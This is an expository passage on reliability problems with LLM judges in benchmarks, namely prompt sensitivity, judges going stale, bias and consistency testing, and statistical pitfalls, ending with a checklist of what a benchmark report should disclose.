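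A benchmark also has to freeze the judge's prompt, because changing the prompt can change the verdicts on the same answers. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B judged whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference, after seeing four worked examples in its prompt. With balanced examples, its acceptance rate was within 2.5 percentage points of people's. When three of the four examples were acceptances, it accepted 86 percent of the answers on one test, where people accepted 56.5 percent, and 83 percent on another, where people accepted 63.5 percent. Making three of the four examples rejections had almost no effect.

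Only one set of examples had three acceptances, and its questions covered a different mix of topics, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. A larger judge might also be less sensitive. But a team that replaced a few examples between releases could easily mistake such a jump for progress.

A frozen judge can go out of date, as HPSv3 and COMET22 seem to have done. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from two answers to a math problem, using answers from either older, weaker models or newer, stronger ones. They used three base models and three training methods.

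All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points. The updated judges remained usable for the older models, scoring between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher in accuracy than the judges trained on older answers.

The problems had correct answers, so the figures may differ for judges of human preference. Newer answers may also have been harder to judge because they came from stronger models, which make subtler mistakes. The results still support keeping the judge fixed within each dated edition of the benchmark, then updating it and rescoring every system for the next edition. Publishing the old and new judges' scores for the same saved outputs would show how much of any change in rank came from the judge. The benchmark can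 use human labels for new systems both to update the judge and to test it, as long as it uses separate labels for each.

### Testing for bias before release

Before publishing a ranking, benchmark designers can use bias tests such as JudgeBiasBench to rule out bad judges. In these tests, researchers alter an answer and check whether the verdict changes. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) also runs each judge twice on identical input, because some verdicts change even when the input doesn't.

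Han and Kim had models judge 500 comparisons three times each. Flash-Lite gave the same verdict every time, but Luna's verdict changed at least once in 19 percent of comparisons and Sonnet's in about 15 percent. If a test found that lengthening an answer changed 15 percent of such a judge's verdicts, much of that could be random variation. A test should therefore count changes in both directions and subtract those that occur without any edit.

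JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 biases, but no list will include every bias that might favor a future system. Passing such tests is a reason to consider a judge, but benchmarks still need human labels on the systems they rank to find errors nobody thought to test for.

A benchmark still needs those labels when its judge has a high agreement figure. Arawjo simulated studies that apply significance tests directly to a judge's scores. For many common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement with people was "almost perfect", probably because even a small bias looks statistically significant when the judge has little random error.

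### What a benchmark report should state

According to a survey that Arawjo cites, only 16 percent of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Proposed guidelines from the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute now ask evaluators to give confidence intervals and to correct for judges' errors. For a ranking that uses a learned judge, readers need at least the following:

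- The exact version of the judge, its full prompt including any examples, and the date when the benchmark froze them.
- The judge's agreement with people on each of the ranked systems, because an average from an older dataset can hide a bias towards one of them.
- The number of human labels for each system or pair, how the benchmark chose the outputs to label, and who labeled them.
- An interval for each score that includes the uncertainty from the human labels as well as from the judge's verdicts, and a note of which systems the data can't separate.
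- Whether any ranked system was trained on the judge's scores, on a closely related model's scores or on text from either, with "unknown" where the developer hasn't said.
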